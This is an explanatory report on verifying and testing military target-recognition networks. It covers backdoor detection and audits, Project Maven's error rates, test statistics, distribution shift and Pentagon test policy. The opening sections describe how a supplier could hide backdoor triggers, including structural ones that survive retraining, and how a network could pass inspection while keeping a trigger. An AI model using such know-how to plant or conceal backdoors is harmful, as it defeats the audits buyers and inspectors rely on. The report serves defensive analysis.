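A buyer can avoid part of the detection problem by controlling the training, most directly by training the network in-house on data it has checked. Where that is impractical, Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the supplier could prove mathematically that it ran the agreed training procedure. The buyer or a trusted source would have to provide the random numbers, or the supplier would have to prove that it had drawn them honestly. Producing the proof takes considerably more computation than the training itself. The method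 suits only buyers who need just computing power from the supplier. Most ministries also need the supplier's expertise in choosing the network's design and data, and a proof that the supplier followed its own procedure does not establish that the procedure is safe.

In a reproducible build, a second team starts from the recorded source code, data and random numbers, repeats every step, and compares the resulting files bit by bit. With ordinary programs, this can expose a tampered compiler, the tool that turns source code into machine code, as long as the second team uses a different one. Training is harder to repeat exactly, because rounding can give two untampered runs different weights unless the teams fix the hardware and software in advance. An exact match shows that the weights came from the recorded inputs, but if someone had poisoned the data, both teams would reproduce the same backdoor.

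Retraining is another possible remedy, but Goldwasser and colleagues show that some backdoors survive additional training on clean data. Starting again from random weights removes anything hidden in the old ones, but a backdoor may also be in the network's structure, such as an extra branch that stays inactive until the trigger appears. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers replaced all the weights and retrained the network on clean data. A structural backdoor still worked 96.2% of the time, while one hidden in the weights worked less than 2% of the time.

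A code audit has its best chance against a backdoor that adds an extra branch to the network, because the branch has to be somewhere in the design. But reviewers can easily overlook it. In a study that Childress and colleagues cite, only 37% of professional reviewers noticed an added branch. A tampered compiler can also insert one after the review, so reviewers need to inspect the compiled version that will run.

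Scanning tools can help with that search. The company Protect AI scanned 4.47 million versions of public models and reported about 352,000 unsafe or suspicious findings, including some possible structural backdoors. Childress and colleagues treat these backdoors as only suspected, because no public analysis has shown that anyone can trigger the inactive branches.

### What each level of access allows

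An audit can establish more when the auditor has more access. Casper and colleagues distinguish black-box, white-box and "outside-the-box" access, the last of which covers such things as source code, documentation and training data. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) instead counts the training data and the process that produced the model as part of white-box access. Two suppliers who promise white-box access may therefore mean different things, so a contract should list each item the auditor will have access to.

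| The auditor has | The auditor can establish | The auditor cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | Error rates on the test pictures; a failure, once some input causes it | That no untested input triggers a backdoor |
| Source code | Faults in units, checks, defaults and logs; unexplained branches in the design | What the network has learned |
| Weights | Stated properties, by proof; weaknesses that attacks using the gradient expose; traces of some backdoors | That there is no well-hidden backdoor |
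| Training data | Wrong labels, missing conditions and suspicious examples | That the supplier trained on this data and nothing else |
| Training process | Whether the recorded code, data and random numbers produce the delivered weights | That the recorded data and design are free of hidden faults |

Each row describes what one kind of access adds. An auditor who has only the source code cannot even measure the error rate. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit needs at least query access, because the answers then come from the actual system rather than a description of it.

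A supplier can also exploit a weakness in query access. Casper and colleagues point out that developers who know the test questions can correct those answers without fixing the underlying flaw. Auditors who have the training data and the developers' internal test results can aim their own tests at conditions the developers neglected.

According to Casper and colleagues, the voluntary outside audits of leading AI systems known by early 2024 had mostly relied on queries. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that outside access to weights, source code and training data is still very limited at the companies developing the most advanced models. An audit's result means little unless the auditors also report what access they had. A finding of no backdoor is much weaker evidence after a week of queries than after auditors have inspected the weights and repeated the training.

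Secrecy is one reason for refusing access, and Casper and colleagues propose ways to audit a model while protecting it. Auditors could work in a secure room at the developer's site and leave without copies. They could also write their tests using a mock-up of the model and have the developer run them on the real one. The second arrangement protects the weights better, but the auditors must trust the developer to run the tests honestly.

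### Inspecting a rival's network

Two states that wanted to limit each other's automated weapons would face the same problem with far less trust. If they agreed that neither side's air-defence network may label an aircraft on a civil air route as hostile, each would want to check the other's network.

Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, compare this with nuclear inspections. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from their warheads. A network gives off no comparable signal of what it will do. Fujimoto and Benz do not consider interpretability mature enough to produce evidence that experts on all sides would accept.

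They propose that states agree on which weights, code, training data and logs to open for inspection, with safeguards for secrets. A precedent for Casper and colleagues' secure room is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sends more than 300 inspectors to nuclear sites. But a nuclear inspector who counts warheads does not learn how to make them fail, whereas an inspector with a rival's weights could calculate patterns that hide aircraft from the rival's air defences. Unlimited queries would help with that even without the weights. A state therefore has a good military reason to refuse the access that a serious audit requires.

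The inspectors would also have to establish that the network they are examining is the one in the weapons. The host could give them a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code calculated from the weights that changes if any weight changes. Matching fingerprints would show that two files are identical without revealing their contents. But someone would have to read the fingerprint from a deployed weapons battery, using equipment that both sides trust, and the host could load different weights the next day.

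Fujimoto and Benz suggest monitoring computing power as well, because large computing facilities are easier to observe than software. They call the link between computing power and military risk a hypothesis that still needs testing. The link seems doubtful for threat identification, because the ACAS Xu networks fit into less than 3 megabytes and a classifier of radar tracks could also be small enough to train on ordinary equipment.

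Even full access to the network might not let inspectors rule out a hidden trigger. The inspected state, in the role of the supplier in Goldwasser and colleagues' theorems, could present a network that treats every civil flight correctly during the inspection and keep the key to a trigger that changes the network's answer. A rival's inspectors could more easily check a separate guard that blocks engagements along civil air routes, because the routes are public and the inspectors could read the guard's code and proof without seeing any weights.

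## Project Maven: estimating how often a network misidentifies

Even a network with no hidden trigger mislabels some vehicles, and testers can find out how often only by counting its errors. Project Maven, the Pentagon's best-known AI programme, has used neural networks to recognise objects in military images since 2017, and a few of its error rates have become public. These rates are old and incomplete, but they are enough to show how an error rate turns into a number of wrong alerts, and how many trials would be needed to support a stronger claim.

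### From drone video to the Maven Smart System

By 2017 American drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. Earlier image-recognition software had worked poorly when weather, lighting or terrain changed. According to *Sensing the Threat* (2026), a report by the American policy group SCSP, this reinforced a belief that only people could reliably interpret complex scenes. Drew Cukor, a Marine colonel at the Pentagon, wanted to try again with neural networks. According to Kraus's *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (2026), a start-up was paid $120,000 to train a demonstration model that put a white dot on the screen whenever a particular object appeared. The deputy secretary of defense approved Project Maven in April 2017.

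Kraus's article reviews *Project Maven*, a 2026 book by the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson. The project is exempt from freedom-of-information requests, so much of the public detail about it comes from her interviews. Kraus admires the book but suggests that military sources may sometimes have given Manson a curated view.

Project Maven sent its first algorithms to Somalia at the end of 2017. They assessed each video frame separately, so the marks on the screen flickered as the network recognised an object in one frame and missed it in the next. Manson explains in Hendrix (2026), *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that the flickering distracted the operators, who soon stopped using the software. They resumed after a Maven contractor joined them and helped adjust it. During one live raid, an algorithm detected a person hiding in bushes whom none of the analysts had seen.

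Google supplied some of the early algorithms but let its contract lapse after its employees protested. The data company Palantir then built the display that became the Maven Smart System. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington research institute CSIS, Maven is the wider programme, which includes the recognition models, and the Maven Smart System is the software that shows their output alongside other data. The version at US Central Command drew on 179 data sources in 2024, including drone video, radar and intercepted signals. A vision model draws a yellow box around a possible target. The user can check the label, compare available weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, and order the attack from the same screen. On the first day of the war with Iran in 2026, American forces used the system to help strike more than 1,000 targets.

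The system also includes a language model, Anthropic's Claude, although a dispute between the company and the Pentagon has put its future there in doubt. Users can question it in ordinary English, and it can look for patterns in thousands of detections. In Bateman and Manson (2026), *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, Manson says language models speed up the steps after targets are found in the images, but do not find the targets themselves. The public accuracy figures are for the vision models, and testing a language model is a separate problem.

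### Sixty per cent and eighty-four per cent

Journalists most often quote accuracy figures of 60% for Maven and 84% for human analysts, which come from a 2024 Bloomberg report. War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, traces both to evaluations by the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which began testing the Maven Smart System for targeting in 2020. Military Times adds that Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather or poor visibility.

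Both outlets describe the measure as how often Maven correctly identified "objects". That could mean the share of real objects that the network found, the share of its boxes that were right, or the share of correct labels on objects already located. The margin of error on the 24-point gap depends on how many objects were judged. If Maven and the analysts had each judged 100 separate objects, the margin would be about 12 points either way, and chance would be an unlikely explanation for the gap. With 20 objects each, the margin would be about 27 points, and chance could explain the gap.

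Maven's early results show how much the choice of measure can matter. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* repeats a report that the first algorithm identified people, vehicles and buildings with about 80% accuracy after a week of combat trials in the Middle East. Kraus reports that early detections were wrong more than half the time. These claims may concern different sites, but they could both be true of one network. Suppose a network finds 80 of the 100 vehicles in a scene but also draws 90 boxes around rocks and shadows. It has found 80% of the vehicles, but 53% of its 170 boxes are wrong.

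Comparing the algorithms with people is also difficult. Manson told The Wire China that the Maven team struggled at first to judge its algorithms because it had no measurements of how well humans did. The team also argued that the comparison was unfair, since an algorithm can search vast areas that no analyst would ever look at. This argument has some merit. If nobody would otherwise search an area, a network that finds 60% of the launchers there finds launchers that would all have been missed. But it also produces false alarms in places where nobody would otherwise have suspected anything.

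In 2026, War on the Rocks called the 60% and 84% the most recent public test data and noted that nobody outside the programme can say whether the gap has since closed, widened or reversed. Most of the newer evidence is not test data. CSIS reports that the system has improved dramatically since the Army's exercises of 2023 and 2024, but the achievement it cites from those exercises is a saving of labour rather than more accurate labelling. About 20 people matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the Iraq war. Manson told The Wire China that an algorithm trained on a large new collection of ship images had recognised a Chinese destroyer in a demonstration for the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, but that accuracy was "not where anyone would want it to be". A drop of sea spray can interrupt tracking on a vessel with a single camera.

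Maven may also have no single current figure to publish. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) took over Maven's image work in 2023. Its director says in GovCIO Media & Research's *NGA Eyes Multimodal AI in Next Phase of Geospatial Analysis* that Maven uses many models because each can be tailored to a different situation.

### From an error rate to a number of wrong alerts

Suppose a neural network examines 10,000 vehicles in drone footage, and 100 of them are missile launchers. The network detects 95% of the launchers and raises a false alarm on 2% of the other vehicles. It flags 95 launchers and 198 of the 9,900 other vehicles, so 198 of its 293 alerts, or about two in three, are wrong.

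The cause is the base rate, the share of all objects seen that really belong to the class sought. If r is the base rate, d the share of launchers detected and f the false-alarm rate, the share of alerts that are right is

rd / (rd + (1 − r)f).

With the same network and different base rates, this gives:

| Launchers among 10,000 vehicles | Launchers flagged | False alarms | Alerts that are right |
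|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,750 | 100 | 98% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 180 | 84% |
| 100 | 95 | 198 | 32% |
| 10 | 9 or 10 | 198 to 200 | 5% |

Launchers usually make up a far larger share of a test set than of the traffic on a real road, because testers need enough examples to test on. The invented confusion matrix for launchers, lorries and buses had 100 pictures of each, and 92% of the "launcher" labels were correct. On a road with 100 launchers, 4,950 lorries and 4,950 buses, the same network would label 90 launchers and 396 other vehicles as launchers, so fewer than one in five of those labels would be correct.

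For nine in ten alerts to be correct with 100 launchers on the road, the developers would have to cut false alarms from 198 to about 10, a false-alarm rate of roughly one in 940. Detecting the five launchers the network misses would barely raise the share of correct alerts.

A person normally checks each alert before anyone fires. If, for illustration, an analyst correctly judges 84% of launchers and 84% of other vehicles, the analyst confirms 80 of the 95 launchers and wrongly confirms 32 of the 198 other vehicles, so 28% of the confirmed targets are still wrong. The check also raises the number of missed launchers from 5 to 20.

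Even this calculation is probably too optimistic, because it assumes that the analyst's mistakes are independent of the network's. The 198 false alarms are the lorries that look most like launchers, perhaps because they are long, covered and half hidden by trees, so an analyst will also find them harder than average to identify. If the analyst wrongly confirmed half of them, most of the confirmed targets would be lorries. An officer quoted in Manson's book described approving the algorithm's conclusions in quick succession.

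People also have little time for each decision. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes the Army's aim of making 1,000 good decisions an hour to choose or dismiss targets. If 20 people shared them equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

The expected number of wrong strikes follows from the same quantities. If N is the number of vehicles seen and a the probability that a false alarm survives every later check and someone fires, it is

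N × (1 − r) × f × a.

With 10,000 vehicles, a 2% false-alarm rate and a = 0.16, that is about 32. The harm depends on who is in the vehicles and nearby. Planners quoted by Manson would accept more errors in a stretch of sea that civilian ships have had time to leave than in a city. Their argument holds unless a fishing boat has stayed behind, because nearly everything left in such an area would be hostile, as in the top row of the table, and a missile that missed would hit water.

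The formula counts only mislabelled images, so it leaves out mistaken strikes with other causes. One example is the strike on a school in the Iranian city of Minab on 28 February 2026, which resulted from an outdated record, according to preliminary findings reported by Military Times.

### How many trials a claim needs

Suppose a supplier claims that its network mislabels at most one civilian vehicle in 10,000 as a launcher. Testers show it n civilian vehicles, and it makes no mistake. If its true error rate is p and the trials are independent, the probability of such a clean result is

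(1 − p)ⁿ.

The testers want to rule out every error rate that would have made a clean result unlikely, say less than 5% likely. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

After n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 3/n. Testers need about 30,000 such trials to bring the bound down to one in 10,000. After a hundred, it is still about 3%.

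If the network makes one mistake in the test, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the testers need 47,000 trials to support the same claim. The network also has a good chance of passing only if its true error rate is much lower than the claimed one. If its true error rate is one in 10,000, it has only a 5% chance of getting through 30,000 trials without a mistake. At one in 100,000, the chance is 74%.

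Testers need separate trials for each kind of error. They can't estimate how often a network misses launchers by testing it on civilian lorries, even 30,000 of them. To show with 95% confidence that the network misses at most 5% of launchers, they need it to identify 59 launchers in a row without a miss, and an army may find it hard to obtain 59 different enemy launchers to photograph.

Errors in the testers' labels also limit the result. Manson told The Wire China that Maven's first labellers, volunteers from the armed services, were inconsistent and sometimes scrawled expletives on the images. If 1% of the labels in a test of 30,000 pictures are wrong, a perfect network will appear to make 300 mistakes. The testers would have to recheck all 300 before they could say anything about an error rate of one in 10,000.

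For the most critical systems, the testing required becomes impractically long. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), by Ricky Butler and George Finelli, examines this problem. Aircraft designers may require that flight-control software fail less than once in a billion hours. By the rule above, testers would need three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Even with a thousand copies running side by side, the test would take more than three centuries. The paper also considers systems that run several separately written programs and compare their answers. Three programs that each fail once in 1,000 hours will rarely all fail together if their failures are independent, but engineers cannot assume independence, and confirming it by experiment would take about as much testing as before.

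Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), partly by asking what a clean record says about the future. Suppose that engineers begin with no opinion about a program's failure rate, treating all rates as equally plausible, and that it then runs for t hours without failing. The probability that it will run for another s hours without failing is

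t / (t + s).

When s = t, this probability is one half, so a program that has worked for a year has an even chance of working for another. Engineers who want to claim a higher probability need strong reasons from another source, such as knowledge of how the program works, and those reasons are scarce for a trained network.

A network that labels vehicles for an analyst to check does not need a failure rate as low as one in a billion. An organised test programme can show that a network meets a requirement of one failure in 10,000, provided that the trials are independent and resemble the conditions of use, and that nobody is trying to make the network fail.

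### Why the trials are not independent

Testers can easily collect 30,000 pictures by filming a few vehicles for a long time. Suppose they take 100 pictures of each of 300 lorries. Pictures of the same lorry are no more independent than video frames from the same pass of a drone. A standard correction for such clusters divides the number of pictures by

1 + (m − 1)c,

where m is the number of pictures per vehicle and c measures how closely their results agree, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always the same). With m = 100 and c = 0.5, the 30,000 pictures are worth about 594 independent ones. The upper bound rises from one in 10,000 to about one in 200.

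Errors cluster in the field as well. An average of one mistake in 10,000 could come from rare, random errors, or from the network misidentifying one uncommon model of lorry every time it appears. In the second case, drivers of that lorry face a much higher risk than the average suggests. If the army next fights in a country where that lorry is common, the error rate there will be much higher.

### Distribution shift from desert to snow

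Maven's networks learned mostly from drone footage of the Middle East. According to Manson's interview in The Wire China, accuracy fell to 30% or lower in the Philippines, where the objects were different and the background was mostly green. In Ukraine in 2022, the algorithms could not recognise tanks or objects in snow, or tell an intact tank from one whose turret had been blown off. Detection scores dropped to between 10% and 30%.

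Distribution shift can take several forms, which affect a test result differently. In the Philippines and Ukraine, the objects and their surroundings looked different, so the measured rates of detection and false alarm no longer applied. Sometimes only the proportions of different objects change. If most of the launchers leave an area, the remaining vehicles look the same and the false-alarm rate stays at 2%, but the share of correct alerts falls, as in the table above. The right label for the same picture may also change. A covered pick-up truck that carried vegetables last month may carry rockets this month, and improving image quality will not help the network tell the difference.

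An overall accuracy figure also depends on the mix of conditions in the test. For example, a network that was right 80% of the time in clear weather and 30% in bad weather would average 60% if three fifths of the test pictures showed clear weather. In a winter campaign with bad weather nine days in ten, it would average 35%.

Operators may not notice the decline. R&D World reports that researchers tested object detectors on data from outside the sample used to develop them. One detector's precision fell only from 94% to 80%, but its recall fell from 85% to 14%. An operator would still see mostly correct boxes on the screen, and would have to search the images independently to discover that about six in seven objects had no box.

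A test on the old data can still help a buyer choose between two networks, because image classifiers that do best on the original test pictures usually also do best on changed ones. The test can't show how much accuracy either network will lose on changed pictures.

Retraining can recover much of the loss. For Ukraine, the Americans collected more satellite images, including pictures of the Russian column on the road to Kyiv, and had companies such as Microsoft and Amazon retrain the algorithms, sometimes overnight. Detection scores then began to rise again. By May 2022 the 18th Airborne Corps was regularly passing possible targets to the Ukrainians, and Kraus reports a record of 267 in one day. But retraining took time, and Manson points out that a network unsuited to the terrain or the enemy's equipment is a particular problem in the first days of a war.

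Frequent retraining also leaves little time to test the result. Probasco describes a 90-day cycle in which companies improved the Maven Smart System's software and soldiers tried it out in exercises called Scarlet Dragon. In one exercise, soldiers noticed that a change in the weather had made an algorithm less accurate, and the developers improved it. This process is good for finding and repairing faults, but it is poorly suited to supporting a claim of one error in 10,000. Testers would need 333 independent trials every day for 90 days, and they would have to start again with each new set of weights.

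An enemy who learns that a network fails in snow, or under a certain kind of camouflage net, will move when it snows and use those nets. Ihor Matviyuk, the director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times that automatic targeting catches less than half of the targets at the front because they are camouflaged. He considers it effective in massive offensives, when targets are not camouflaged. His company leaves the final decision to strike to a human operator.

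### Five partial remedies

Testers can stratify a test set by conditions of use, such as desert by day or forest in snow, and measure the error rate in each group. A commander can then weight the rates by the conditions expected in the next campaign instead of relying on the testers' mix. The number of trials needed rises quickly as conditions are added. Four kinds of terrain, three kinds of weather, and day or night make 24 groups. If each group needs 59 launchers to show a miss rate below 5%, the test needs 1,416 launcher trials.

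The method assumes that the testers have thought of every condition that matters and that the pictures in each group are typical of it. A list of conditions written for Maven before 2022 might well have included snow, but perhaps not tanks without turrets. Haugh, Sparrow and Tate (2018), in *The Status of Test, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation (TEV&V) of Autonomous Systems*, state the same requirement for training data. It must represent the whole range of inputs the system will meet, and its labels must be correct and complete. They want someone to check and accredit such data, as the Pentagon already does for simulations.

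**Simulation.** A computer can render a million images of a launcher, in any weather and from any angle. If the network made no errors on them, the rule of three would put the upper bound on its error rate at three in a million. That bound would apply only to rendered images, just as the proof about the taxiing aircraft covered only generated ones. To show that the network makes mistakes equally often on real images, testers need real images, and the number they have again limits what they can claim.

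Simulation is therefore more useful for finding failures than for proving that they are rare. In *An Introduction to Framework Adaptations for Additional Assurance*, a Naval Postgraduate School report on networks that help aircraft refuel in flight, Lyon (2022) proposes a sequence that includes formal methods, simulator and laboratory tests, and flights on a substitute aircraft. Lyon combines these methods because existing test rules assume a well-defined domain, while a network's range of possible inputs is nearly infinite.

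A network's scores are calibrated if labels with a score of 90% are correct 90% of the time. In 2021, an experimental US Air Force targeting tool reported 90% confidence but was right about 25% of the time in real conditions. Major General Daniel Simpson told Defense One that it was "confidently wrong" and blamed unsuitable training data.

Engineers can often improve calibration without retraining. They divide the last layer's numbers by a constant T before applying softmax, choosing the T that makes the scores best match the results on a separate set of labelled pictures. The numbers 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1 for launcher, lorry and bus gave scores of 66%, 24% and 10%. With T = 2 they give 50%, 30% and 19%, so launcher is still the top label but has a lower score.

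This works only while the pictures in use resemble the ones used to set T, and a change in the base rate is enough to make the scores wrong. Suppose a network chooses only between "launcher" and "not a launcher", and its scores are calibrated on a set in which half the vehicles are launchers. A score of 90% then means odds of 9 to 1. On a road where one vehicle in 100 is a launcher, the odds before looking at the picture are 1 to 99 instead of even, so the odds afterwards are 9 to 99. The correct probability is about 8%, although the screen still shows 90%. The army's software can correct for this if the army knows the new base rate, but often it will not know how many launchers the enemy has.

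A system can abstain from giving a label when its score is too low and refer the picture to a person. Suppose that, in the example with 293 alerts, this removes 60% of the false alarms and 20% of the correctly identified launchers. That leaves 76 correct alerts and 79 false ones, so about half are right instead of a third. Analysts have to review the other 138, which are the hardest pictures.

Abstention works only if the network is less confident when it is wrong. The Air Force tool would rarely have abstained, despite being wrong most of the time. Abstention also requires someone with enough time to look at the picture, and a crew facing a missile may have only seconds.

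**Conformal prediction.** This method replaces the single label with a set of labels and guarantees how often the set includes the right one. It needs a trained network and some labelled pictures that the developers did not use in training. With 99 such pictures and a target of 90%, it works as follows:

1. For each picture, subtract the score of the correct label from 1. A large result means that the network gave the right answer little support.
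2. Sort the 99 results and take the 90th smallest. Suppose it is 0.80.
3. For a new picture, list every label whose score is at least 1 − 0.80 = 0.20.

If the scores are 66% for launcher, 24% for lorry and 10% for a third class, the set is "launcher or lorry". An operator who sees both words may look again, but might have acted on "launcher, 66%".

The proof does not depend on how the network works. If the new picture comes from the same source as the other 99, its result is equally likely to have any rank among the 100. The probability that it has a rank from 1 to 90, so that the set includes the right label, is therefore at least 90%. The guarantee holds even for a bad network, but its sets will be large and many will be useless.

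The guarantee is an average over all pictures, so if one vehicle in 100 is a launcher, the sets could leave out "launcher" for every real launcher and still be right 99% of the time. Engineers can fix this by calculating a separate cut-off for each class, which also keeps the guarantee valid when classes become more or less common. A useful 99% guarantee for launchers then requires at least 99 labelled launchers. No cut-off helps with an object outside the list of classes, such as the whaling ship that the submarine's classifier labelled as a training ship. The proof also fails when new pictures come from a different source, as happens with snow, a new theatre of war or a clever enemy.

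### The Army's trials in 2026

The US Army is now testing a smaller system that would run on drones. ExecutiveGov, a trade publication, reported in 2026 that the Army's C5ISR Center, which develops command and surveillance technology, had tried out its aided target recognition with an operational unit and used soldiers' comments to adapt it for drone missions. "Aided" means the software helps a soldier identify targets. The Army trains the models on images of targets in a range of environments so that they can find hidden or camouflaged ones in poor conditions. It plans a live flight test at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona.

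This approach addresses some of what went wrong with Maven. Soldiers took part early, which they had not done in Somalia, and varied training images should reduce the loss of accuracy when the terrain changes. But ExecutiveGov's report contains no error rates, and soldiers' comments cannot replace them, because a soldier notices a false detection, such as a box around a bush, more easily than a launcher the network missed.

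The flight test's design will determine what it can establish. Suppose that drones make 20 flights over the same ten civilian vehicles and the network never labels one as a target. If the 200 observations are independent, the upper bound on the false-alarm rate is 1.5%. If the network's answer depends almost entirely on the vehicle, there are effectively only ten trials, and the bound is about 26%. Flying over 200 different vehicles once each would give much stronger evidence from the same number of observations. Yuma is also in a desert, so even a perfect result there would not show how the models perform in forest or snow.

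Before the test, the C5ISR Center is combining target recognition with software that lets drones work as a team. A commander might take agreement between several drones as confirmation, but drones that run the same network and see the same lorry from similar angles are likely to make the same mistake. At Yuma, the Army could measure how often this happens. If each of two drones mislabels 5% of the civilian vehicles and their errors are independent, both will mislabel the same vehicle 0.25% of the time. If the trial finds that both do so 4% of the time, the second drone's agreement adds very little evidence that the label is right.

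## The Pentagon's test offices: who checks a system before it is fielded

The Army plans to run the flight test at Yuma itself and will presumably also decide whether the results are good enough. For large weapon programmes, American law also requires a second evaluation from outside the service that wants the weapon. Whether a particular target-recognition network gets that evaluation depends on how the Pentagon classifies the network and, since 2025, on how many testers it still employs.

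### Developmental and operational testing

Developmental testing comes first. The programme office, which buys the system, and the contractor check the parts and then the whole against the written requirements, and fix what fails. This is mostly verification. In operational testing, ordinary soldiers, sailors or pilots use the system in conditions as close to combat as practical, to find out whether it helps them do their job. This is validation, and it can expose faults in the requirements themselves, such as criteria for identifying missiles that a friendly Tornado jet returning to base also meets.

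Each service has its own operational test agency, separate from its programme offices. Congress considered this separation insufficient and in 1983 created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E). For major programmes, DOT&E approves operational test plans and then reports to the defense secretary and Congress on whether the tests were adequate and whether the system is fit for combat. A major programme may not enter full production until it has completed operational testing. Under the law, simulation alone does not count as an operational test.

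The law also generally bars the contractor's employees from helping to conduct the test, except in roles they would fill in combat. This exception could be wide for AI. In Somalia, a contractor worked beside Maven's operators and adjusted the software. A test that included such a person would measure the network and that person's adjustments together, so the result would not apply to a unit that had only the network.

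### What Directive 3000.09 covers

Weapons with autonomous functions are also subject to the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, usually called Directive 3000.09. The department issued it in November 2012 and, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), last updated it in January 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further ...". A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, but its software may find, track and identify them first.

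The directive requires realistic testing of both kinds, including against opponents who adapt. If machine learning changes how a system operates, the system must be tested again. Senior officials must also approve most autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and before fielding, though the deputy secretary can waive this review for urgent military need. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written about the 2012 version, explains that the directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a "human in the loop", contrary to common belief. The 2023 revision added ethical principles, a decision flowchart and a working group, but Breaking Defense reported that it imposed no major new limits.

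The same recognition network can fall into any of four positions, depending on what surrounds it:

| How the network is used | Category | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| It finds a launcher, and a drone attacks without further input | Autonomous | Required |
| It labels incoming missiles, and a base's defences fire unless the crew stops them | Autonomous, supervised by an operator | Exempt |
| It points out a launcher, an officer selects it, and a missile homes in on it | Semi-autonomous | Exempt |
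| It adds a launcher to a list, and an officer separately orders an air strike | Usually treated as outside the directive | None |

Patriot in automatic mode fits the second row, so it would probably need no senior review today, even though it has made some of the best-documented misidentifications. The testing requirements would still apply.

The last row describes a tool like the Maven Smart System, which recommends targets and leaves the decision to a person. If such software is built into a weapon, it is part of a semi-autonomous weapon system and the directive's testing rules apply. If it runs as a separate program on a headquarters screen, it can make the same errors, but it is hard to fit into the definition of a weapon.

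CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, published after the White House ordered a revision of the directive in June 2026, objects to this reading. Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that the Pentagon still looks for autonomy in the drone or munition, although the software that assigns targets increasingly makes the decisions. They would count any agent, "whether embodied in a munition or running as the software that commands one", that can select and engage targets without an operator. Read literally, this would still leave out a tool whose recommendations an officer has to approve, so the tool would stay in the last row even if the officer only clicks through a list.

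Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* recommends a smaller change, tightening the existing definitions. It attributes much of the confusion to people who use "semi-autonomous", "operator-supervised" and "lethal autonomous" interchangeably.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, prompted both proposals. It gave the defense secretary 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. The deadline was 3 September, and no new version appears to have been announced publicly since. Until one is published, the 2023 text is the best guide to the rules.

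The general rules for buying software still require some testing of tools that fall outside the directive. In March 2026 the deputy secretary made the Maven Smart System a programme of record, a status that normally brings a regular budget and formal requirements that testers can check the system against.

### A review in 2023 and a smaller test office in 2025

The Air Force asked the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine how well it could test AI. Their report, *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems for the Department of the Air Force* (2023), found that the service had long tested aircraft and weapons but had no comparably mature, standard process for systems that contain AI. It recommended that the service appoint a general or senior civilian to lead AI testing, train more people to do it, and test continuously from design through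 use in the field. Continuous testing is needed because developers may retrain a network overnight, whereas a missile's guidance can stay the same for years after its final test.

The recommendations called for more testers and more testing, but in May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a reorganisation of DOT&E that reduced its staff. His memo cut the office's authorised civilian posts by about three quarters, from 126 to 30, according to Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, which draws on the memo and a GAO review. The memo also removed all but one of the senior executive posts and ended contractor support within seven days. Press reports at the time put the staff cut at about half, probably because they counted filled posts rather than authorised ones. In the memo, Hegseth projected savings of $300 million a year.

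As of February 2026, DOT&E's oversight list included 15 of about 110 active projects in the middle tier of acquisition, a scheme for rapid prototyping and fielding. DOT&E was not formally overseeing tests of the other roughly 95, though the services' own test agencies may have tested them. DOT&E staff warned that the services could use such fast-track routes to avoid the operational tests that the law requires.

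### The strategy of January 2026 and the case for speed

Hegseth's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (the administration's name for the Defense Department), issued in January 2026, aims to make the armed forces "AI first" and to have new commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release. It also created a board to remove obstacles, and the board can waive requirements not set by statute, including those for testing. It can't waive the operational test of a major programme, because the law requires that test. Directive 3000.09 is department policy, so the board could apparently waive much of what it requires.

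Hegseth gave his reasons in a speech at SpaceX the same month. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, an NPR report, he called it unacceptable that the department worked in committee cycles lasting months and years. He argued that in a race, the danger of moving too slowly would "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not do quite what its users intend. Bondar and Mande make a related argument from the war in Ukraine, where Russian forces learn from every engagement. They think the United States cannot learn as fast by deliberating, so it should start experimenting in its own exercises now. They also want systematic evaluation of the software, so that the force knows where the software fails.

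NSPM-11 also orders faster adoption. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the memorandum describes its aims as meeting surging demand for AI and assuring that fielded systems are robust, steerable and controllable.

The most developed version of the argument is that moving quickly produces evidence. In September 2026 Hegseth started Project Agincourt to prepare a new command for autonomous warfare. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* reports a letter in which the project's leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser, promise that nobody will declare a system ready "on paper". The department is to use competitions, exercises and performance in combat to decide which systems to buy in quantity and which to drop.

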